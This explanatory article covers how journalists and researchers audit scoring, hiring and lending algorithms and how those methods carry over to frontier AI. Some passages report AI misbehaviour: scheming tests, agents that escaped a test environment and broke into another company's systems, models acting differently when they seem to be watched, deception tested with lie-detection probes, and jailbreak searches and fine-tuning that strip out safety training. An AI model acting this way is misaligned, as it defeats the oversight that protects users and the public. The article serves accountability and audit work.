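# Auditing frontier AI from outside: lessons from investigations of risk-scoring, hiring and lending algorithms

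## What algorithm audits are and how journalists came to run them

An algorithm audit is a structured test of how an automated system behaves, usually against a stated standard. The system might score defendants for a court, rank job applicants or set the price of a loan. Since the early 2010s, journalists and academics have run many such audits, mostly without help from the developers, and have worked out how to get evidence about software they cannot inspect directly. Outside evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now have much the same job of checking whether a company's claims about its system are true.

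A case from 2012 shows the basic procedure. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for her own name and got an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. A search for a colleague's name brought up an ad from the same company that didn't mention arrest. One pair of searches proves little, so Sweeney collected the ads Google served for more than 2,000 real people's names, some likely to belong to Black people and others to white people. Ads suggesting an arrest record were up to 25% more likely to appear for the Black names. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out that the study leaves the cause open. Advertisers might have targeted the names on purpose, or Google's software might have favored whichever wording drew more clicks.

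Metaxa and colleagues also explain how an audit differs from the tests that companies run on their own products. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different users and studies the users, whereas an auditor studies the system. An ordinary software test passes or fails each case, but an audit uses many cases together to support a conclusion about the whole system. An auditor can also work without the company's consent, although the audit uses some of the company's server time.

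*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of actual performance with expected behavior, so the choice of standard matters as much as the test. This definition makes audits precise but narrow. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took up a complaint by Sean McDonald and Ben Gansky that such work crowds out the prior question of whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. The complaint is partly fair, because an accurate risk score may still be a bad way to decide who stays in jail, and no error rate can settle that. But it is a weak reason not to check the error rate.

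### First-, second- and third-party audits

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. The company's own staff do first-party audits, its contractors do second-party audits, and people with no contract with the company do third-party audits.

The auditors with the best access tend to publish the least. In-house teams can see almost everything but rarely disclose what they find. One exception came in 2018, when the public learned that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, Sasha Costanza-Chock said in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* Third-party auditors publish their findings but have the least access.

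Companies value being able to say that a third party audited them. pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid outside academics to examine its code and then marketed the resulting paper as a "third-party audit". Several pymetrics employees were co-authors, and many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. HireVue, another screening company, required readers of its contractor's report to accept a non-disclosure agreement, and critics said the company misrepresented the results.

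The two 2022 papers define these labels differently, even though Raji co-wrote both. Raji and colleagues use "third-party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do an audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini would call that a second-party audit. Raji and colleagues add that the work of journalists and academics, though important, is not conventionally an audit. They advise looking past the label to the actual arrangement, including who chose the auditor, who paid and who controls publication.

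A third-party audit of frontier AI can be defined as an audit by an organization that did not build the system and is not controlled by the company that did. This includes both a non-profit that negotiates access and a newsroom that investigates uninvited. An uncooperative audit is done without the developer's permission or help, as is most journalism on scoring systems.

### The older method: matched applicants

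Algorithm audits descend from a method of testing whether landlords and employers discriminate. According to Oh and Yinger, scholars and community groups first used it on housing in the 1950s. Two people with equivalent qualifications, one white and one Black, ask the same agent about a home, and the researchers compare how the agent treats them. In the spring of 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran a national version, sending about 300 white and 300 Black testers in matched pairs to ask about homes advertised in newspapers across 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reported discrimination in both sales and rentals. HUD has repeated the study about once a decade.

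The method is covert because people questioned about discrimination give answers that make them look good. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, gives this as the main reason for running field experiments instead of surveys.

Researchers later ran the test on paper. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Two human testers always differ in more than race, and they may behave differently because they know what the study is looking for. A paired test on paper avoids these problems by comparing two inputs that differ only in the trait under study, so a gap in the responses is hard to attribute to anything else.

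These audits involve lying to people and wasting their time. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues argue in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014; a 2021 handbook reuses the title and shares two authors) that scholars tolerate the deception only when the question is important. Their example is a Columbia business professor who in 2001 mailed restaurants a made-up complaint of food poisoning to study customer service. The dean disowned the project, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

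The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general rather than investigating particular landlords. Online, though, a handful of companies hold most of a market, so an audit of web search is in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits would look more like investigative reporting than a representative survey, and that the companies being audited would fight back.

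### Algorithmic accountability reporting

Some reporters were already auditing algorithms when Nicholas Diakopoulos, a fellow at Columbia University's center for digital journalism, gave the practice a name and a method in December 2013. *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013) starts from the decisions software makes when it ranks, classifies, associates and filters people and information. The public has an interest in the results, but the usual ways of learning about them often fail because companies plead trade secrecy and US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold a contractor's code on the same ground.

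His alternative is reverse engineering. Every algorithm takes inputs and produces outputs, so a reporter who varies the inputs and records the outputs can form a theory of how the algorithm works. This is easiest when both are visible, for instance through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a system. Diakopoulos sent 110 sex-related words to the autocomplete features of Google and Bing to see which each company blocked. Both companies had said publicly that they filter such suggestions, so he could judge the results against their own policies.

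Auditors can often see only an algorithm's outputs. News organizations obtained New York City's rankings of its teachers through a records request, but not the data behind them. An analysis of the scores still found a correlation of only 24% between the same teacher's results with different pupils or classes, which is weak for a score meant to measure the teacher.

Audits typically go wrong when they try to explain a pattern, because an algorithm's outputs can show that the pattern exists but seldom show why. During the 2012 presidential campaign ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected thousands of the Obama campaign's emails from recipients, along with survey answers about who they were. It reported that in one instance the campaign was targeting by age. After the election the reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which correlates with age. Diakopoulos's remedy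 is ordinary reporting, which means interviewing the designers where possible and reading the documents.

ProPublica's "Machine Bias" series, which began in May 2016, made journalists' audits of algorithms widely known. It included an analysis of COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos cites the series first when describing how covering algorithms was becoming a regular newsroom beat.

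### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues compared five ways for an outsider to study an algorithm. They wrote about internet platforms, but the designs apply more widely.

In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. The precedent is American Airlines' SABRE booking system, which favored American's own flights. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system for this reason, and in 1984 regulators made the operators of such systems disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Without such an order, companies keep their code secret, and publishing it can help spammers. Expert reviewers could read the code in confidence, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would tell them enough. No line of a modern program instructs it to discriminate, and its behavior depends on the data as well as the code. Reddit had published most of its ranking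 code, yet expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did, and some resorted to running data through it and looking at the results.

A user survey (a "noninvasive user audit" in the original) relies on people to report what a platform showed them or to share their records. It doesn't interfere with the platform and is unlikely to break its terms of service. But users aren't randomly assigned to groups, so a difference between groups can have many causes. This makes mistakes like ProPublica's about age more likely. People also misremember what they did and adjust their answers to fit what they think is expected of them, a bias that has produced error rates as high as 50% in other surveys. Software that captures the screen automatically would help reduce these errors.

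Scraping means automatically collecting data from pages or services built for human visitors. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix web addresses one after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping suits public information, but it too lacks random assignment. In 2014 it also carried a real risk of breaking US anti-hacking law.

A sock-puppet audit is the type of audit most like the résumé study. Researchers invent users, often automated, and compare how the system responds to them. *The Wall Street Journal* did something similar when it simulated shoppers with different locations and browsing histories. It found that the distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the variation in prices at Staples, an office-supply chain. Invented users can also have traits that real volunteers might not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV infection. However, the method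 involves deception, exposes researchers to legal risk and may disturb the system under study.

A crowdsourced audit replaces the automated users of a sock puppet audit with paid or volunteer people. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five audit designs, largely because the law seemed to forbid software from imitating users but allow people to do the same scripted tasks. They called this distinction absurd. Their preference therefore depends heavily on US law as it stood in 2014 and is weak evidence that sock puppet audits are worse experiments.

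### How a frontier model differs from a scoring system

A scoring system takes a defined set of facts about a person and returns a fixed kind of output for a defined decision. A court's software might turn a defendant's record into a number from 1 to 10. Everyone gets the same kind of number, so an auditor can compare groups. If the score predicts an outcome, the auditor can also check old cases and count the mistakes. One measure is the false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flagged, which an auditor can calculate when each case has both a flagging decision and a known outcome.

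A frontier model accepts almost any text, can reply with an essay, a program or a refusal, and may answer the same request differently the next time. One model drafts contracts, tutors children and looks for flaws in software, so there is no single decision whose errors an auditor could count. An auditor can measure how often the model is wrong only after picking a task, writing the prompts and setting a rule for grading the replies, and the company can dispute each of those choices. Diakopoulos had a milder version of this problem with autocomplete, where he found that the variety of language makes it hard to know which queries to test.

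Frontier models also change more often than earlier algorithms did, though search engines and shops were already altering their software without notice in 2013, so Diakopoulos advised reporters to send all their queries at once. Auditing differs more from this earlier work when a model acts as an agent, taking actions such as running commands or visiting websites in pursuit of a goal. The auditor then has to judge a long record of steps instead of one output, and the damage may be on somebody else's computer.

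A risk score doesn't depend on who requests it, but a frontier model's answer can. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models identical tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, much as résumé experiments vary the applicant's name. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. If a model identifies a user as an auditor, that auditor may therefore see better behavior than the public does.

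Breadth may be the hardest of these differences to handle. The AI Now Institute recalls that Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any template. Auditing a frontier model as a whole poses the same problem, but a specific claim about a model, or a specific use of it, is easier to audit. If an employer uses a frontier model to rank résumés, the auditor again has a fixed output and a defined decision to test, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's method works almost unchanged.

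In 2026 several kinds of outsider evaluate these models. Specialist non-profits such as Transluce and METR do much of the technical work. University researchers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, while newsrooms mostly test publicly available products. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate systems for clients. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies; METR says it takes no money from those companies. Evaluators have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, as Krywko notes, so each must decide what to test.

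## Deciding what to test and how much access the test needs

A worry such as "this hiring software is biased" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which applicants to compare, what to measure or how large a difference counts as bias. Once an auditor has settled those points, they can usually tell what access the audit needs. An outsider can often test a claim about which applicants the software selects, but rarely a claim about why it selects them or what the company knew when building it.

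### Turning a worry into a claim

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write the requirement as a formula. Let f stand for the system and g(f) for how far it overshoots a limit, so that the system complies when g(f) is zero or less and fails when it is positive. If the auditor decides that selection rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points, then

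g(f) = |selection rate for men − selection rate for women| − 0.05

A tool that selects 30% of men and 22% of women fails, with g(f) = 0.03. Both rates are averages over a population of applicants, so the auditor also has to specify that population. The same tool might select men and women at the same rate among recent graduates but not among parents returning to work.

Other worries require a different g. "This model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is a claim about the worst case, so g(f) is the harm score of the most harmful reply to any request in some set, minus the highest score the auditor will tolerate. A thousand queries are decent evidence about an average but poor evidence about a worst case, because the next query may be the one that gets the model to give the explanation.

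Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption (the null hypothesis) and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the auditor must prove that it doesn't, and the company does best by handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the company has a reason to provide evidence. The auditor also sets a tolerance, which is the acceptable risk of condemning a system that complies.

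New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, leaves these choices open. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption the audit should test. As Cen and Alur point out, a significant result can only be evidence against a presumption, not confirmation of it. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, collecting more data won't produce the significance that the rules require.

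For frontier models, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing assessments to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Apollo tests models for scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

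- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An outsider can begin to test the model's tendencies with an ordinary account. They would need training records to learn what training rewarded, and internal logs to learn what the model did inside the company.

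### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system, commonly output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it might write. An auditor who sees only replies has to repeat a yes-or-no question many times to learn that the model answers "yes" 30% of the time, while the probabilities can show this at once.

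White-box access lets an auditor read a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples. A company can allow nearly all of this while keeping the weights on its servers, by running the auditor's tests through an API. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access.

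Outside-the-box access, also their term, covers material about the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. None of it directly shows how the finished model behaves. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues explain in *Auditing AI* that the same hiring data can produce a discriminatory or a fair system, depending on how the developer uses it.

Information about the training procedure is better evidence about the developer's choices. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. It took until 2019 for the company's own data scientists to find that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the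 weighting. Measuring the effect would still have required access to the running system.

Some events leave no trace in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but its point about timing is sound. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

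Testing a claim about a model's hidden objective usually requires access to both the model's internals and its training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams looked for such an objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. This result fits the general pattern, though one game can't show that outsiders always fail.

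### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that a limited number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. Auditors also choose the queries, so they tend to find the kinds of problems they already had in mind.

White-box access improves the search. The auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer, then make them step by step. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. However, outsiders have gotten part of this benefit without the companies' help. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a white-box search on an openly available model.

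Fine-tuning is harder to replace. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it, and researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do what was asked. This matters most when outsiders can fine-tune the model themselves or when its weights might leak.

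Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its replies to self-described conservatives and liberals, but might miss the topic on which it panders. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If the activations carry no information about users' politics, the model can't be adjusting its answers to match them. In practice the auditor learns only that particular classifiers failed to find a difference, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

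While lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for source code, and close to what Sandvig and colleagues concluded about code audits, but it isn't an argument against access to weights and activations, which are different from source code.

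Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and want a reason for anything beyond it. They argue that only the trained model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Querying the model also exposes few trade secrets, and it lets the auditor try situations that haven't come up yet and run the same test on different systems. They doubt that an auditor needs more access for Local Law 144, because the law concerns selection rates and not the process behind them. They acknowledge that black-box tests can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

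The two papers disagree less than their titles and slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny, whereas Cen and Alur want the auditor to work out what evidence the claim requires and request it. Cen and Alur's approach is more useful to someone dealing with a reluctant company, because a specific request with a stated purpose is harder to refuse than a general demand for openness. But they go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect the system's behavior in practice. That is true only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and the system treats the auditor like any other user. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as an unsolved problem.

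### Access levels for frontier models

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that an auditor needs time and information about the model as well as access to it. They combine all three into access levels, which they match to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Access Level 1 consists of black-box access, limited information and at least 20 business days. This is much more than a paying customer gets, because the evaluator can query versions of the model from different stages of training and versions that weren't trained to refuse, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. When a public chatbot declines to answer, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, refuses to share it or has a filter in front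 of it. An evaluator at Level 1 can usually find out. "Black-box audit" can refer to testing with either public access or Level 1 access, so a reader should check which one a report means.

At Access Level 2 the evaluator also gets output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the responses of the safety filters, and the ability to fine-tune the model on any data. The company also describes its own evaluation methods in detail. Access Level 3 adds activations and gradients (measures of how small changes would affect the output), full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days for testing.

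Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 access for minor updates, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They based the levels on public information and their own reading of the code, so the levels are more useful for describing the access an evaluator wants than as a legal standard. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators' access fell well short of these levels. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators having white-box access to a closed model. In September 2026, leading companies committed to giving some evaluators employee-like access, but the terms were still being negotiated.

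The companies' security objection has some merit. Researchers have shown that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who learns how to get around a safety filter knows something that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards such as restricted APIs and non-disclosure agreements make Level 2 clearly achievable. As a precedent for deeper access, Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site.

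Charnock and colleagues accept that one kind of access can partly make up for the lack of another, but they doubt that it can fully replace it. If time is short, for instance, output probabilities can give a precise result from fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through queries, even for an auditor who has all the training data.

### What extra access buys

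In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or computing power. For each of three tasks they trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the information available to an auditor and outputs the audit's answer. They varied the probe's depth of access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts it received, and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers). They ran each combination 64 times.

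In one task the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between the rates at which a yes-or-no classifier predicts "yes" for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some toward large gaps and others toward small ones. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

More queries, up to 100, cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it.

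Larger probes also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this result probably overstates how much computing power an audit needs. With 100 queries, each probe had to take in 5,450 numbers, which left the smallest ones with a single neuron per layer. A working auditor could subtract one group's rate from the other's instead of using a probe.

Another task was to catch a company that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but had a similar level of confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

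Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of data or computing power, because a bare "yes" doesn't reveal which input produced it. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average across all budgets still reached only about 0.69, so many manipulated answers remained hard to spot even with access to the internal layers.

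The access needed also depended on how carefully the company cheated. In a cruder version of the cheating, the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs are near the model's dividing line between yes and no, so their raw scores are close to zero. Access to those scores was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. These were versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without those instructions. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

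Internal access improved the probes here, and one layer was enough for a large gain. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers averaged an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. That first layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. From the reply text alone, however, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to black-box auditing, because the probes received the text as compressed word counts, without word order. A human reader or another language model might do better with the same transcripts.

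With the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one kind, models denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful intention. In another, models under similar pressure changed their usual answer, and the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More transcripts generally made performance on unfamiliar kinds slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognize instructions to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor who reports that a lie detector works should therefore specify which kinds of lie it was tested on.

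These figures help an auditor decide what kind of resource to ask for more than how much of it. Two of the tasks used small synthetic classifiers, and the third used open-weight models and lies from a benchmark, so none tested a closed frontier model in ordinary use. The researchers also trained their probes on cases where they knew the right answer, which an auditor seldom does, and many of their charts show only the best of the 64 runs. Within those limits, the results partly support Charnock and colleagues' doubts about substitution. More data largely made up for missing access in estimating a fairness gap and came close to doing so in detecting familiar lies, but it did not help an auditor who had only yes-or-no answers and suspected that the company had swapped those answers.

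### Matching the claim to the access

The table lists the least access that could support each claim. That access doesn't guarantee an answer, and deeper access may strengthen the evidence.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool selects men more often than women | Black-box access, or records of its real decisions | The result depends on which applicants the auditor tests |
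| A public model will give a particular dangerous answer | Black-box access through an ordinary account | One confirmed example is enough, but doesn't show how common the problem is |
| A model lacks a dangerous capability | A version that doesn't refuse, preferably with fine-tuning | Failure to find the capability is never complete proof |
| The company returned the model's real answer to a query | Raw scores or output probabilities, and internal layers if the cheating is careful | The company might falsify the internal data too |
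| A reply is a lie | The reply text and a way to check it, with one internal layer if possible | Detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| A model has no hidden objective | Weights and training data | Current methods can find an objective but can't rule one out |
| Training did not reward subversion | Training procedure, data and records | The finished model is only indirect evidence |
| A model never attempted subversion inside the company | Logs of internal use | Gaps in the logs weaken the claim |
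| The company knew about a flaw before release | Internal test results and correspondence | Testing the model can show the flaw but not who knew of it |

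## Obtaining records from public bodies

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for records it holds. The body must release them or cite an exemption, and the requester can appeal a refusal and often go to court. When a government agency uses an algorithm, an outside auditor can use these laws to get evidence that the agency wouldn't volunteer. This evidence is usually documents, sometimes data, and very occasionally the model itself.

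The right covers records that already exist. An agency generally doesn't have to answer questions or write an explanation, so "How does your fraud software work?" is a weak request. A stronger one names documents:

- The contract, the tender and the vendor's proposal show what the agency paid for and what the vendor promised.
- Validation studies show how well the system predicted, and for whom.
- The list of input variables, with their weights if possible, shows what the system takes into account.
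- Scores matched with outcomes let an auditor count mistakes, as ProPublica did with Florida court and jail records in its COMPAS story.
- Source code shows how the developers built the model, but an auditor usually needs the trained model file as well to score anyone.
- Internal bias tests and staff manuals show what the agency knew and how it told staff to use the scores.

Requesters first have to find out that a document or system exists. In April 2022 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, came across a white paper in which Spain's social security agency boasted of using "big data to fight fraud". The reporters asked for the technical documentation. The agency refused much of the request but released the variables used in its calculations.

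### What 42 requests produced

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, the law professors Brauneis and Goodman tested how far US public-records laws reach by filing 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs used by state and local governments. They wanted to know what policy judgments the programs contained and whether an outsider could assess how useful and fair they were.

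Brauneis and Goodman almost never obtained the information they sought about public agencies' algorithms. The main exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which supplied the factors and weights in its child-welfare model and a detailed account of how researchers had developed it. Elsewhere, companies and agencies made overly broad claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle. Many agencies had never written down what they wanted the algorithm to achieve or checked whether it did so, and their contractors had told them little about how they built it.

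The professors chose widely used and well-reviewed programs, so the typical local system may be even less well documented. They also concluded that agencies could become much more transparent without releasing source code, which helps requesters because vendors fight hardest to keep their code secret.

Agencies can prevent part of this problem when they buy the software. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that governments weigh a vendor's openness alongside its price and make data-sharing a condition of the contract. These measures don't help a requester when the contract is already in place, but that contract is still worth requesting because it may give the agency rights to documents it has never asked for.

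### Common refusals

Officials rely on exemptions even where the law defines public records broadly, according to *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a study of US records laws and technologies such as license plate readers. If an agency claims trade secrecy, a requester can ask for the validation studies instead of the code, or for a copy with the secret passages removed.

It helps to plan for a refusal when writing the original request. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), sent to federal agencies in August, the US non-profit Protect Democracy asks for an index of anything withheld, with the grounds for each document. Where an agency can't separate secret material from the rest, it must say what proportion is secret and how that material is spread through the document. US lawyers call such an index a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. Courts normally require one only after the requester has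 sued.

Agencies that look for fraud often argue that disclosure would help people evade detection. A group called Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset") asked the Dutch government for the criteria in SyRI, software that combined official databases to find possible welfare fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's reply that lawbreakers would then "know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate". A Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI in 2020, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how it worked.

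The argument that disclosure would help people game the system has some force for details that a claimant can falsify. It has almost none for age or gender, and it doesn't justify withholding an agency's overall error rate. A requester can therefore ask for the variables without their weights, a retired version of the model, or totals by group.

Privacy is a better objection, since training data and scores describe real people, many of them poor or ill. An agency can remove names and addresses, but people may still be recognizable from the remaining details. The requester can settle for summary tables, or ask for the model and run it on made-up data.

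An agency's reply that it does not hold a requested record is harder to appeal than a refusal to release one, but the reply can itself be a finding. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to reporters it had never audited its fraud model for bias. An auditor should ask the agency to confirm in writing that it never did the work in question, because a failed search for a document is weaker evidence.

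### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The fullest disclosure so far came from Rotterdam, which used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year the model scored the city's roughly 30,000 recipients between 0 and 1, and officials referred the top 10% for investigation. Some of these people only had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

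Getting the model took nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes sending more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, appealing in almost all of them, and paying fees in places such as Ireland. Lighthouse published the investigation with *WIRED* in March 2023 and centered it on Rotterdam, largely because the city disclosed more than anyone else.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the city disclosed its records in stages. The city's first response included the source code for training the model, the variables and their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. In the fall of 2022, after sometimes contentious negotiation, the city agreed to hand over the trained model.

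Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with histograms of each variable. The reporters found real rows of the training data in the page's code, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters moved the data to secure storage, used it for the analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

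*WIRED*'s account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, says the team negotiated its access under freedom-of-information laws. That is true of the model but less so of the training data, which The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) attributes to luck. An auditor in a similar investigation can't count on getting both. The city had also stopped using the model by the time it released it, which probably made the decision easier.

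#### How the reporters tested it

The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Its score combined the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person.

Braun and colleagues first checked for statistical parity, which means that two groups are equally likely to get a high-risk label:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

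Here d = 1 means the model labels the person high risk, and G is the group, such as women or men. They scored the people in the training data and compared the share of each group above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10% of scores. This comparison shows whether women are flagged more often but not whether gender is the reason, since the women may be younger than the men or more likely to have children.

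They then checked for controlled statistical parity, which requires equal treatment of people who are otherwise the same:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for all the other information the model has about a person. The reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This is a paired test in which each person is their own match. Only someone who can run the model at will can do it on this scale.

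With everything else held constant, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to cross the threshold. Setting all the Dutch-proficiency variables to "poor" rather than "strong" made people 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. Age was the most important variable, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

Parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group, but in the controlled test, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things parents had in common, such as having been in a relationship.

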